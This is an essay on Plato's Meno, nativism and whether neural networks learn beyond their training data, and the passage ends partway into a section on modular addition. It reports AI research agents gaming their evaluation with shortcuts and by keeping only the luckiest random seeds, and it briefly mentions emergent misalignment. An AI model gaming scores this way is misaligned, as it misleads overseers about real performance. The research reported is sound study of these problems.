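# Whether learning systems come to know more than they were taught, and what built-in structure explains it

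## Plato's puzzle about learning, and how a network is trained

People and machines that learn often give right answers to questions that nobody taught them to answer. A four-year-old says sentences she has never heard. An artificial neural network, a computer program that adjusts itself to fit examples, can name the animal in a photograph that was not among them. The learner seems to end up knowing more than the lessons contained, and philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about where the extra knowledge comes from. Nativists hold that the learner starts with much of it, while empiricists hold that the learner starts with little beyond general means of learning and gets the rest from experience.

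The dispute goes back to Plato's *Meno*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato* dates to about 385 BCE. In it, an untaught slave boy reaches a truth of geometry by answering questions, and Socrates concludes that the boy already had it in him. Few readers today accept the theory of earlier lives that Socrates builds on this, but the puzzle behind it remains. Neural networks give it a new form because engineers can record everything they give a network to learn from and inspect its state before training, neither of which was possible with the boy.

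### Meno's paradox

Plato sets the conversation in 402 BCE. Meno, an aristocrat of about twenty from Thessaly, asks Socrates whether virtue can be taught. Socrates replies that they must first find out what virtue is. He refutes the three definitions Meno offers, and Meno complains that talking to him is numbing, like touching a torpedo fish. Meno then objects to the search itself. He asks, how will Socrates look for something when he does not know at all what it is? Which of the things he does not know will he set up as his target? And if he happens to find it, how will he know that this is the thing he did not know?

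In Plato (1924), in *Meno*, the translation by W. R. M. Lamb, Socrates calls this a captious argument and restates it as a dilemma. With its unspoken first premise written in, it runs:

1. For any given thing, a person either knows it or does not know it.
2. A person who knows it cannot inquire into it, because there is nothing left to find out.
3. A person who does not know it cannot inquire into it, because he does not know what to look for.
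4. Therefore nobody can inquire into anything.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks that inquiry happens has to reject one of them. No single sense of the phrase "does not know" makes both premise 1 and premise 3 true. Early in the dialogue, Socrates uses a very strong Greek expression for knowing nothing whatever, and in a note in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Meno*, the translator takes it to hint at the question of whether knowing is all or nothing. Gail Fine makes that question central in *The Possibility of Inquiry*. If not knowing a thing means being in what she calls a cognitive blank about it, premise 3 is plausible, but premise 1 is false because it leaves out everyone who has some idea of the thing without fully knowing it. If not knowing means only falling short of full knowledge, premise 1 is true and premise 3 is false.

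Fine thinks Plato answers the puzzle by rejecting premise 3, because a person with relevant true beliefs can inquire without yet having knowledge. The book's reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* finds this suspiciously quick for a puzzle that occupied so many ancient philosophers, and adds that Meno seems to have distinguished correct belief from knowledge before he met Socrates. That is a fair objection to Fine's account of Meno's mistake, but it does not undermine her diagnosis of the argument.

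### The geometry lesson

Socrates replies to Meno that learning is really recollection. To demonstrate this, he calls over one of Meno's slaves, a boy who speaks Greek and has never studied geometry. Socrates draws a square in the sand with sides 2 feet long. The boy works out that its area is 4 square feet, and that a square twice the size would have an area of 8. When Socrates asks how long the sides of the larger square would be, the boy says they would clearly be twice as long.

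So Socrates draws a square with sides of 4 feet. It holds four copies of the original, so its area is 16. The square they want has an area of 8, which is double 4 and half of 16, and the boy agrees that its side must be longer than 2 feet and shorter than 4. He tries 3, but that gives an area of 9 instead of 8. Socrates asks again, and tells him that he may point to the line if he would rather not calculate its length. The boy swears that he does not know.

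The boy needs permission to point because the side of a square of area 8 is the square root of 8, about 2.83, and no whole number or fraction equals it exactly. If he had kept proposing numbers, he would have come closer but never found the exact length.

Here Socrates pauses to tell Meno that the torpedo's shock has helped the boy make progress. The boy was confident at the start that he knew the answer. He now realizes that he doesn't, so he will be glad to search for it.

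In the last stage, Socrates adds three more squares of area 4 to the first, making a large square of area 16. He then draws a diagonal across each of the four so that the diagonals form a tilted square in the middle. He asks how big the tilted square is, but the boy does not follow, so Socrates takes it in smaller steps. Each diagonal cuts its small square in half. The tilted square contains four of these halves and the original square contains two, so its area is twice as large, or 8. Socrates asks which line produces this square. The boy points to the line across the small square, and Socrates tells him that experts call it the diagonal.

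### The recollection thesis

Socrates first presents the thesis that what people call learning is remembering as something he has heard from priests, priestesses and poets. On this account, the soul is immortal, has lived many times, and has learned everything in those lives. Everything in nature is related, so a person who remembers one thing can discover the rest if he keeps searching.

After the lesson, Socrates argues that learning is recollection. The boy gave only his own opinions, he says, so they were already in him. Meno can vouch that nobody ever taught the boy geometry, because the boy grew up in his house. The boy must therefore have had the opinions before he was a human being, and if the truth about things is always in the soul, the soul must be immortal.

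Socrates' inference that the boy acquired his true opinion before birth is much weaker than the other steps. Even if nobody had taught the boy geometry before that day, he may have acquired the opinion in the previous few minutes, by reasoning from things he already believed about squares and numbers. Socrates does not consider this. Earlier lives also don't solve the puzzle, since a soul that learned geometry in a former life would have faced Meno's dilemma then. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Socrates changes his wording when he restates the thesis after the lesson. He describes the soul as always in a state of having learned, which leaves no moment at which it did the learning. With that wording, the thesis is less a story about memory and more an early theory of innate ideas.

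Interpreters have mostly read it in one of two ways. On the latent-knowledge reading, the truths themselves are in the mind from the start, and questioning uncovers them. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness in ancient philosophy* finds this idea in the *Meno*, the *Phaedo* and the *Phaedrus*. On the capacity reading, the boy starts with an ability, or a tendency to move towards the truth when someone questions him well, and later arrives at the particular truths. In a modern version of this reading, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy ascribes to some philosophers and experimental psychologists, evolution has given human beings a specialised capacity for basic mathematics.

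Plato's wording leans towards latent knowledge, since Socrates predicts that the boy will come to understand by recovering the knowledge from within himself. But the lesson supports only the capacity. The boy's wrong answers came out of him just as his right one did, and nobody wants to say that his soul had stored the belief that doubling a square's side doubles its area. The difference is that he gave up the wrong answers once he had counted the squares, which was an exercise of judgement. Later in the dialogue, Socrates and Meno agree that people have neither knowledge nor true belief by nature, which is hard to reconcile with the latent-knowledge reading and leaves room for the capacity reading.

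Fine defends a third position. She argues that Plato posits only prenatal knowledge. On her reading, the soul lost all of this knowledge at birth, so the boy has none of it, even latently, when Socrates begins questioning him. The reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* replies that Socrates speaks of the boy taking up knowledge himself *from himself*, and that when Plato uses similar Greek elsewhere, what is taken up is already present in its source. In the *Phaedrus*, for example, people take up customs from Zeus that he already has. The reviewer's reading of this phrase seems more convincing than Fine's.

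Another objection, which applies on any reading, is that the demonstration relies on leading questions. Socrates insists that he only asks questions, but many of them contain the answer, and in the last stage the boy mostly agrees. The boy never proposes the diagonal, which Socrates draws himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Historical Controversies Surrounding Innateness* (2008), the *Meno* has never counted as a significant defence of nativism because it is too easy to suspect that Socrates feeds the boy the solution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that the questions are leading but argues that the boy still had to see for himself how the result followed from what he already believed. Whether he was therefore taught is a question closely paralleled in the later training of networks. The objection somewhat weakens the case for recollection,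 since the lesson is evidence that the boy could assess an answer but not that he could have found it.

Socrates tells Meno that he would not confidently assert most of his argument. But he will fight for the belief that people become better and braver by inquiring into what they do not know.

### Three problems that Plato runs together

Recollection has to do several jobs in the *Meno*, and the difficulties it answers are separable.

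One problem is how an inquiry can start, since a person with no idea what a thing is has nothing to aim at. Fine calls this the targeting objection. The boy does not know which line he is looking for, but he knows what a square is and what "double" means, so he can specify the line as the "side of a square with an area of 8" before he finds it. To meet the objection, he needs only some true beliefs and a description built from them, not a memory of a former life.

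Another question is how an inquirer recognises the answer on meeting it. Meno raises this in his last question, but Socrates leaves it out when he restates the dilemma. In geometry, the boy can test a line without knowing beforehand whether it is the right one, by building a square on it, working out the area and comparing that with 8. Two lines failed this test and one passed. Meno has no such test for virtue, so his question remains unanswered there. Recollection is meant to help, since a person trying to remember a name recognises it when it comes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same comparison, but grants that we know only "somehow" that we have the right name. This describes a feeling of recognition without explaining why anyone should trust it.

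We still have to explain how someone can know more than experience has shown them. The boy saw a few rough squares in the sand, but if he understood the lesson, he knows something about every possible square. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leibniz, the German philosopher who defended innate ideas around 1700, argued that experience shows only particular things that happen to be so, whereas the boy comes to know that the relation must hold. Something besides the drawings must explain the difference, and Leibniz thought it was something innate.

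Solving one of these problems need not solve the others. Someone trying the keys on a ring in a strange door knows what she is looking for and will recognise it when the lock turns, and her success requires no inborn knowledge. A small child learning to talk, by contrast, sets herself no target and checks no result, yet she ends up with a command of grammar that seems to exceed what she has heard. Fine's account of Plato partly separates the problems, since on her view true belief explains how inquiry is possible and recollection explains how it can succeed. She admits that Plato does not spell out how recollection does this.

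### Chomsky's "Plato's problem"

The linguist Noam Chomsky called the question of how people come to know so much from so little evidence "Plato's problem". His main case is a child's first language. In his "poverty of the stimulus" argument, he claims that the speech children hear is too limited to account for what they come to know. His solution is that humans have a genetically fixed language faculty, Universal Grammar, which determines much of a grammar's form in advance. Chomsky's "Plato's problem" covers only the last of the difficulties in the *Meno*, the origin of knowledge that goes beyond experience. It does not cover how a search begins or how the searcher recognises success, and a child acquiring a language is not searching in Meno's sense.

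In *Platonism Then and Now*, a master's thesis in classics at Leiden, Meenakshi Ramesh argues that Chomsky's paradox differs in kind from the one in Plato's *Meno*. Ramesh also argues that Plato's account requires the Forms, the unchanging objects, such as Equality itself, from which he thought knowledge ultimately derives. Nothing in human genetics corresponds to the Forms. Ramesh is right about the paradox, but the objection about the Forms depends on reading the *Meno* together with the *Phaedo*, the later dialogue in which Plato brings the Forms into his argument for innateness. The geometry lesson in the *Meno* does not mention them.

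Dominic Scott, in *Recollection and Experience*, holds that Plato used recollection to explain the higher learning that philosophers do, not the everyday acquisition of concepts. If he is right, Chomsky has applied recollection to the kind of learning Plato left out, since nearly every child masters a language and very few people become philosophers. Scott's view fits the way Socrates begins the lesson. He checks that the boy speaks Greek, which he treats as a prerequisite, and shows no interest in how the boy learned it.

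Older rationalists such as Descartes and Leibniz thought that reason working on innate ideas could reach truths about the world that observation could not. Chomsky also calls himself a rationalist, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Historical Controversies Surrounding Innateness*, he uses the label to stress his continuity with their nativism and does not share their faith in this kind of insight. The innate grammar he proposes is a feature of human biology and does not give people insight into the nature of reality.

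Even so, the label is not arbitrary. Plato and Chomsky both argued that a learner's experience is inadequate to account for what the learner knows, so something must already be present in the learner. The question takes the same form for neural networks, where we can at least say exactly what the experience was.

### How a network is trained

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers. A photograph goes in as the brightness of each of its dots, and a text goes in as code numbers for its words or pieces of words. Simple computing units, usually arranged in layers, connect the input to the output. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the results, applies a fixed operation to the sum (a common one replaces any negative sum with zero) and passes the outcome on. The pattern of connections between units is the network's *architecture*, which its designers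 choose and normally don't change. Training changes the weights. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, has billions of them. Before training, the weights are usually random and the network's outputs are useless.

The smallest possible network is enough to show the process. It has one unit and a single weight, *w*, and all it does is multiply:

output = *w* × side

Suppose the network has the same task as the boy, but for squares of any size. Given the side of a square, it must return the side of a square with twice the area. The correct answer is always the side times the square root of 2 (about 1.414), but nobody puts that number into the network. It gets one training example, a side of 2 with the correct answer 2.83. If *w* starts at 2, the network's output for a side of 2 is 4, which was the boy's first answer.

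Training needs a measure of how wrong an output is, and this measure is the *loss*. A common choice is the square of the error. The error here is 4 − 2.83 = 1.17, so the loss is about 1.37. The next thing to find is the *gradient*, the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. For this example it equals 2 × error × side, or 2 × 1.17 × 2, which is about 4.7. The figure is positive, so raising the weight would make the loss worse and lowering it would make the loss smaller. *Gradient descent* is the procedure of moving the weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss, and then doing the same again:

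new *w* = old *w* − step size × gradient

With a step size of 0.05, one step lowers the weight from 2 to about 1.77, which brings the output to 3.53 and the loss to 0.49. Another step brings the weight to about 1.63, and after ten steps it is near 1.42, with an output of 2.84. The procedure uses an error and a direction in which to reduce it, without any rule about squares or diagonals. Training a large network repeats the same cycle with billions of weights, computing a separate gradient for each from the average loss over a batch of examples.

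A low loss on the training example shows only that the network fits that example. To find out whether it does more, its makers use *test data*, cases they kept out of training. When the little network is given a side of 5, which it has never had as an input, it returns about 7.1, close to the correct length of 7.07. Correct performance on cases outside the training examples is called *generalisation*. One example was enough here because the architecture can only multiply its input by a fixed number, so a weight that is right for one square is right for all of them.

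Engineers usually train large networks in two phases. The first and longer phase, *pretraining*, uses broad data. For a language model, it typically means predicting the next piece of text throughout an enormous quantity of writing. The second phase, *fine-tuning*, starts from the weights that pretraining produced. It uses examples that people have chosen for a purpose, such as good replies to questions, or rewards for outputs that people prefer. In most cases, fine-tuning still uses gradient descent.

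The one-weight network can go through a small version of this, with the ten steps above as its pretraining. Its new example comes from a related task, tripling the area of a square, where a side of 2 should give 3.46. Five more steps move the weight from 1.42 to about 1.71, close to the 1.73 that tripling requires. The network can then no longer double a square, because the new training changed its only weight. A network with billions of weights can learn a new task and still keep much of what it learned in pretraining.

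## What it means to go beyond the training instructions

The one-weight network that learned to double squares was trained on a single example, a square with a side of 2, yet it returned a side of about 7.1 when given a side of 5. This went only a little beyond its training, because the network was still doing the task it was trained on. A network that proved a new theorem would have gone beyond its training in a much stronger sense.

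Whether a system knows more than it was taught depends on what counts as teaching. A system's *training instructions* are everything people explicitly give it to learn from: examples, labels (the answers attached to examples), rewards, and any written rules or demonstrations. The one-weight network's instructions were two numbers, 2 and 2.83. They did not include its architecture, even though the architecture made a single example enough. A large language model has two sets of instructions, the enormous body of text from pretraining and the much smaller set of examples from fine-tuning. Most experiments test only whether a model went beyond its fine-tuning examples, which it can often do by drawing on its pretraining text.

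Going beyond the instructions comes in several grades, and each needs its own test.

| Grade | What the learner does | Test |
|---|---|---|
| New case | Answers a question of a kind it trained on, for an input it did not train on | Keep a random share of the examples out of training |
| New combination | Handles familiar parts in an arrangement it never met | Keep every example of that arrangement out of training |
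| Implied fact | States or uses a fact that follows from many examples together but appears in none | Ask for the fact in a form unlike the training examples |
| Better than the teacher | Gets more answers right than the source of its labels | Score both against correct answers that the student never received |
| New result | Finds something that nobody knew | Set an open problem and check the answer independently |

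A system can pass one of these tests and fail another that looks easier. The last two compare the learner with other people or systems as well as with its own examples.

### Memorised and leaked answers

A program that stored all its training examples and looked up the answers would score perfectly on them but could not answer anything else. Testing it on cases kept out of training reveals the failure, unless the answers entered the training data some other way. Much pretraining text comes from the internet, where people publish test questions with their solutions. Because of this overlap, which researchers call *contamination*, a model may reproduce an answer that its testers believe was not in its training data.

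A learner can also get the right answer by a shortcut. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents try to improve a training method, which was tested on tasks that included judging solutions to mathematics and programming problems. The agents noticed that the most frequent answer to a mathematics problem was often the correct one. For the programming problems, they worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which models tended to be right. These shortcuts don't require any ability to judge a solution, and because they don't rely on leaked answers, holding back test data would not have prevented them.

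### New cases and new combinations

In *Generalization without systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested whether networks that handle new cases also handle new combinations. Their data set, SCAN, consists of commands in a small artificial language, such as "jump around right", which a network has to translate into a sequence of actions for an imaginary agent. They used recurrent networks, which read a command word by word and carry a running summary forward.

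Lake and Baroni divided the commands into training and test sets in several ways. With a random division, the networks got almost everything right, according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019). They did very badly when the test commands called for longer action sequences than those in training. They also did very badly when "jump" appeared in training only in its simplest use, with the answer JUMP, while "walk", "run" and "look" appeared in all sorts of commands. The networks mostly could not work out commands such as "jump twice", which anyone who understands "walk twice" can work out after learning the word "jump".

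The random division rules out little besides a lookup table. Nearly every test command closely resembles commands in the training set, so a network could do well by relying on these similarities, without a general rule for "twice". Withholding the longer commands with "jump" from training removes the similar commands.

The failure is understandable, because the networks had picked up regularities that really exist in the training set, as *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) points out. "Jump" never combines with "twice" in that set, so a network that learns that the two never combine still fits every example. The same paper introduces an architecture that did substantially better on SCAN than other recurrent networks. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), which disputes that SCAN necessarily tests for strong generalisation, mentions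 a more suggestive experiment by Liska and colleagues. They trained copies of one network, each with different starting weights, to combine functions. A small number of the copies learned to do it compositionally, although they had the same architecture as the ones that failed.

All of these were small networks that learned an artificial task from scratch, so their failures are weak evidence about large language models. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) ran a test similar to the one with "jump" on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They fine-tuned it on the inputs and outputs of 19 simple arithmetic functions, each with a meaningless name. They included examples of combining eight of the functions, then tested the model on combinations of the others. It beat the baseline by 6% when it had to feed one function's output into another, and by 20% when it had to add or subtract their outputs.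 Treutlein and colleagues call the ability weak.

### Facts that no example states

In the main experiment in *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with labels containing random digits, such as "City 50337", and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of each one's distance and direction from known cities. One example gives the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. Each hidden city had 5,045 examples, none of which contained its real name.

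A single distance leaves many possibilities, since all the places 16,900 km from Sydney form a circle on the globe. A second distance normally narrows these to two points, and a third leaves only one. So the examples together determine where City 50337 is, and anyone who knows a little geography can identify it as Paris.

The fine-tuned models named the right city 56% of the time on average. They could also use this fact to answer a related question. When asked to choose the food people eat in the hidden city, with dishes from neighbouring countries as the wrong options, they gave the correct dish a probability of 57%. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the question included none of the distances. Treutlein and colleagues call this *inductive out-of-context reasoning*, in which a learner draws a conclusion from evidence that is scattered through its training and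 absent from the question.

The design rules out several simpler explanations. The random digits give no hint of the city. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, so the model could not guess Paris from a short distance to Versailles, and noise in the distances made it harder to match them with figures memorised in pretraining. A general tendency to answer "Paris" would not raise the model's score above the baseline, which measures how often it gives the same answer when asked about a different hidden city. Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the training statements into the prompt of a model that had not trained on them. It essentially failed, which suggests that the fine-tuned models had worked out the location during training and not when they were asked. However, the researchers did not try to get the best possible results from the prompted model.

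The same models show how narrowly a new case can differ from training. Their distance estimates for known cities they had not trained on were off by 283 km on average, a modest error when the distances run to thousands of kilometres. They did worse on cities closer than 2,000 km, probably because they had never had to output such a short distance.

Another task, with biased coins, shows even more clearly that no single example contains the answer, because the training data recorded individual flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The models were poor at stating the bias, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave 80% a higher probability than models trained on other coins did. From these probabilities alone, the researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases with GPT-3.5 and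 8 of 8 with GPT-4.

The word "reasoning" may overstate what these models do. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that in many published cases fine-tuning had essentially added a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers that is added to the network's internal signals whatever the input and pushes its outputs towards some general concept. When they trained such a vector by itself, the model generalised in the same way. On this account, many of the models acquired a strong leaning rather than drawing a chain of inferences. But it is hard to see how the same push on every input could by itself lead a model to link five labels to five different cities.

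Experiments on five language models in *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) suggest that a single mechanism, the association of concepts during training, produces both correct implied facts and false ones. The model appears to deduce a new fact when the concepts are causally related, and hallucinates when they are not. A test of implied facts should therefore count the false implications a model draws as well as the true ones. Socrates' pupil similarly came up with both his wrong answers about the square and his right one himself.

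In some later findings under the same heading, models go further than their examples warrant. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reviews several findings by Betley and colleagues. In one, a model trained on examples of insecure code could state that the code it writes is insecure, which is a true summary of the examples. In another, training a model to give bird names from the 19th century made it act as if it were from that century. The names may suggest this but don't imply it, since a modern historian of ornithology would use the same ones. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely, is an overextension of this sort.

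### Doing better than the teacher

Systems that learn from rewards may have no teacher to copy. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess and other board games by playing against itself. It is more puzzling when a student trains on a teacher's answers, including the mistakes, and becomes more accurate than the teacher.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They let a small model stand in for the people. Each experiment has three steps:

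1. Fine-tune a small model on correct answers. This is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher label new examples, and fine-tune a large model on those labels. This is the student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of the best the student could have done.

They then calculate how much of the distance between teacher and ceiling the student covered:

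performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has gained 12 points out of a possible 20, so the performance gap recovered is 0.6. A student that only matched its teacher would score 0, and one that matched the ceiling model, which was trained on correct answers, would score 1.

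The students outperformed their teachers in nearly every setting, but by very different amounts. On 22 sets of language questions, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, they sometimes recovered more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size, but almost nothing with the smallest teachers. They usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer.

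The one-weight network shows how a student can improve on its labels by averaging out scattered errors, although it will still learn consistent ones. Suppose a careless teacher says that squares with sides of 1, 2 and 3 need sides of 1.5, 2.7 and 4.3 to double their area. Every label is slightly wrong. The network can only multiply by a fixed number, so it cannot reproduce all three. The number that fits them best is 1.414, the square root of 2 to three decimal places, because these particular errors happen to cancel out. If the teacher instead made every answer 10% too long, the network would learn to multiply by about 1.556, and its answers would also be 10% too long.

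A large model has far more capacity to fit its teacher's mistakes, and Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited examples it would reproduce the teacher perfectly and recover nothing. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the examples. Yet larger students copied the teacher's errors less than smaller ones did. The researchers also added a term to the loss that favours confident predictions, even when they contradict the teacher. For the smallest teacher and largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%.

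The labels were only as good as the teacher, so they cannot have supplied the student's better answers. Those answers may still have come from pretraining. The pretraining text contains plenty of competent human work, so the student was trained on examples of better performance than its teacher's before fine-tuning began. Burns and colleagues call this *pretraining leakage*.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured how much depends on pretraining. They took copies of two language models saved at successive points in pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, and trained each copy on labels from a much smaller teacher model. The task was to judge chatbot replies for helpfulness or harmlessness. The earliest copies, roughly the first 15 for Pythia, failed to beat the teacher. Later ones succeeded, and then the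 gains levelled off. Yao and colleagues kept the pretrained weights fixed and trained only a simple output layer on top, so whatever gave the later copies their advantage was in place before the teacher supplied any labels. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) likewise treats the gain as drawing out features the student already has.

This seems right for language models, but pretraining is not the only way to surpass a teacher, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses a mathematical case in which student and teacher can represent the same functions. The student trains on a limited number of the teacher's labels, which prevents it from reproducing the teacher exactly, much as having only one weight prevents the doubling network from reproducing its teacher's mistakes.

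Better methods can recover much more of the gap, at least on a particular data set. In Wen and colleagues' project, two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods for judging chatbot replies and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Their best method also worked on the mathematics and programming tests. But the agents could submit predictions for scoring without limit, which encouraged tricks such as keeping only the luckiest random seeds. When the researchers tried another of the top methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was half a point, which was within the noise.

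### Results that nobody had

An open problem has no known answer that a model could copy from a teacher or find in a leaked answer key. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of such problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues the questions Paul Erdős left behind, chose 68 that were still unsolved in August 2026 for their significance and difficulty. An AI model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours.

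Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, tested five models on the 68 problems. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets, which do not count towards the score, brought Astra's total to five. Reaching that total cost more than $220,000 in computing.

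One of the five problems concerns sets of numbers in which no two different selections have the same total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős, who began work on the problem in 1931 at the age of 18, conjectured that the largest number in such a set of *n* numbers can never be less than some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best construction mathematicians had found brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for any fraction, however small, some set has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

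Adamczewski and Bloom designed the test in *FrontierMath Erdős* around complaints that the mathematician Terence Tao had made about earlier claims for AI. Tao observed that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and that outsiders cannot tell how much human help a system received. The test used a list of problems fixed in advance, and the models worked without guidance or internet access. Their proofs were checked in Lean, which rejects any proof that is persuasive but wrong. Nobody had a proof of any of the statements in August 2026, so no model could have memorised one. But the models could consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, so they did not have to invent their techniques.

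The score may understate what the models can do, since they must translate any argument into Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems earlier in 2026, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A running record on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Most of these solutions came from outside the fixed-budget runs, so the count does not measure how often an attempt succeeds.

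The proofs are also a much harder test of combination than SCAN. A Lean proof applies only permitted steps to results already in the library or proved along the way, and a proof of an open problem arranges those steps in a way nobody had before. On SCAN, Lake and Baroni's networks could not combine "jump" with "twice". The comparison somewhat favors Astra, which had hours to work and could test its drafts in Lean, while the older networks had to translate each command on the first try.

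### Whether it is all recombination

The systems' data already implied some of these results. The identity of City 50337 follows from the distances and ordinary geography, and any proof that Lean accepts follows from axioms. A sceptic could therefore accept all the results and still say that the systems only recombined what their data implied, which doesn't count as going beyond their lessons. But axioms imply all their theorems, including those that nobody will ever find, so by that standard no mathematician who proved a theorem from known axioms has gone beyond the textbooks either.

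The reply is stronger as a claim about how far the solutions are from the existing literature. Adamczewski and Bloom follow Tao in treating contamination as a matter of degree. At one extreme, a model reproduces a solution already in the literature, and towards the other it combines known results in ways that amount to real research. They concede that solutions to open problems often synthesise existing ideas, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small adjustment that everyone had missed. Most of the problems Bloom chose had received a great deal of attention over several decades, which makes an easy adjustment less likely. Astra's six successful attempts at one problem also appear to contain three distinct arguments, so it was probably not replaying a single near-solution from its training. But Adamczewski and Bloom had compared the proofs only superficially, and mathematicians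 had yet to digest them.

For other results, the data did not imply the answer. The SCAN examples do not imply that "jump twice" means jumping two times, since they are equally compatible with "jump" never combining with anything. A teacher's labels, taken at face value, imply that the teacher's mistakes are correct. A learner that answers correctly in these cases has favoured one way of generalising from its examples over others that fit them at least as well, and calling the answer a recombination does not explain why. The difference came from the starting weights in Liska and colleagues' experiment and from the amount of pretraining in Yao and colleagues'.

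## Whether what a network acquires is knowledge

Late in the *Meno*, Socrates compares a guide who knows the way to the city of Larissa with one who has never been there but has a true opinion about which way to go. Both get their travellers to Larissa, so true opinion guides action just as well as knowledge does. Meno wonders why anyone values knowledge more.

Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which were said to run away unless someone tied them up. True opinions are useful while they stay, but they stray until their owner ties them down by working out why they are true, and then they become knowledge. Socrates says this working out is what he and Meno earlier called recollection. He made a similar point about the slave boy, whose new opinions about the square were still like a dream. They would become knowledge if people questioned him about the same things many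 times and in many ways.

Both guides reach Larissa, so a high score on test data does not show which one a network resembles. But if a flood carries off a bridge, the guide who knows the country can find another crossing, while the other is lost. One test of knowledge is therefore whether a system stays right when conditions change. Another is whether its answers come from the rule that makes them true or from a shortcut that happens to give the same answers. The most demanding test is to set a new task that depends on the same rule, such as asking the guide to draw a map.

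### Reasons, reliability and tacit knowledge

Socrates' account resembles the view that knowledge is justified true belief. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) compare this view with four other definitions and ask what each would require of a language model. Someone who counts five oranges on a table knows there are five because counting gives her a reason to believe it. But a justified true belief is not always knowledge. Suppose a man sees a dog in a field and mistakes it for a sheep, while a real sheep stands elsewhere in the field, out of his sight. He has a reason to believe there is a sheep in the field, and he is right, but only by luck.

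Reliabilists, of whom Alvin Goldman is the best known, hold that knowledge is true belief from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The believer need not be able to explain the process, so the view suits networks, which can seldom explain their outputs. But it is hard to say how wide a range of conditions the process has to handle, since even the guide with a correct opinion is reliable until the bridge collapses.

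Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, held that people know more than they can tell. He called this *tacit knowing* and found support for it in the *Meno*. He argued that if all knowledge could be clearly stated, nobody could recognise a problem or look for its solution. A scientist starting an investigation has only a vague idea of what she may find, and relies on hunches and a growing sense that the clues fit together. Polanyi thought Plato's theory of recollection anticipated this.

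In the conference draft *Tacit Knowing in Plato's Meno*, Simpson (2026) objects that Polanyi takes Meno's paradox and the theory of recollection out of their context in the conversation. Meno raises the paradox when he is frustrated and wants to escape further questioning. Socrates answers with a story chosen to appeal to Meno and keep him searching, so recollection may not be Plato's settled theory of knowledge. Simpson grants that Polanyi is partly right, because Socratic inquiry starts from opinions that fall short of knowledge.

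This is a good objection to Polanyi's reading of Plato, and the Larissa passage strengthens it, because Socrates there does not call anything knowledge until someone has worked out the reason for it. The objection does not count against tacit knowledge itself, since people recognise faces and balance on bicycles without being able to say how. But anyone who credits a network with tacit knowledge needs a way to distinguish that knowledge from a table of stored answers, which requires looking inside the network.

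### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, did this for a small network that performs *modular addition*, which is addition as on a clock. Their clock has 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. Adding 100 and 50 goes past the end of the clock and gives 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

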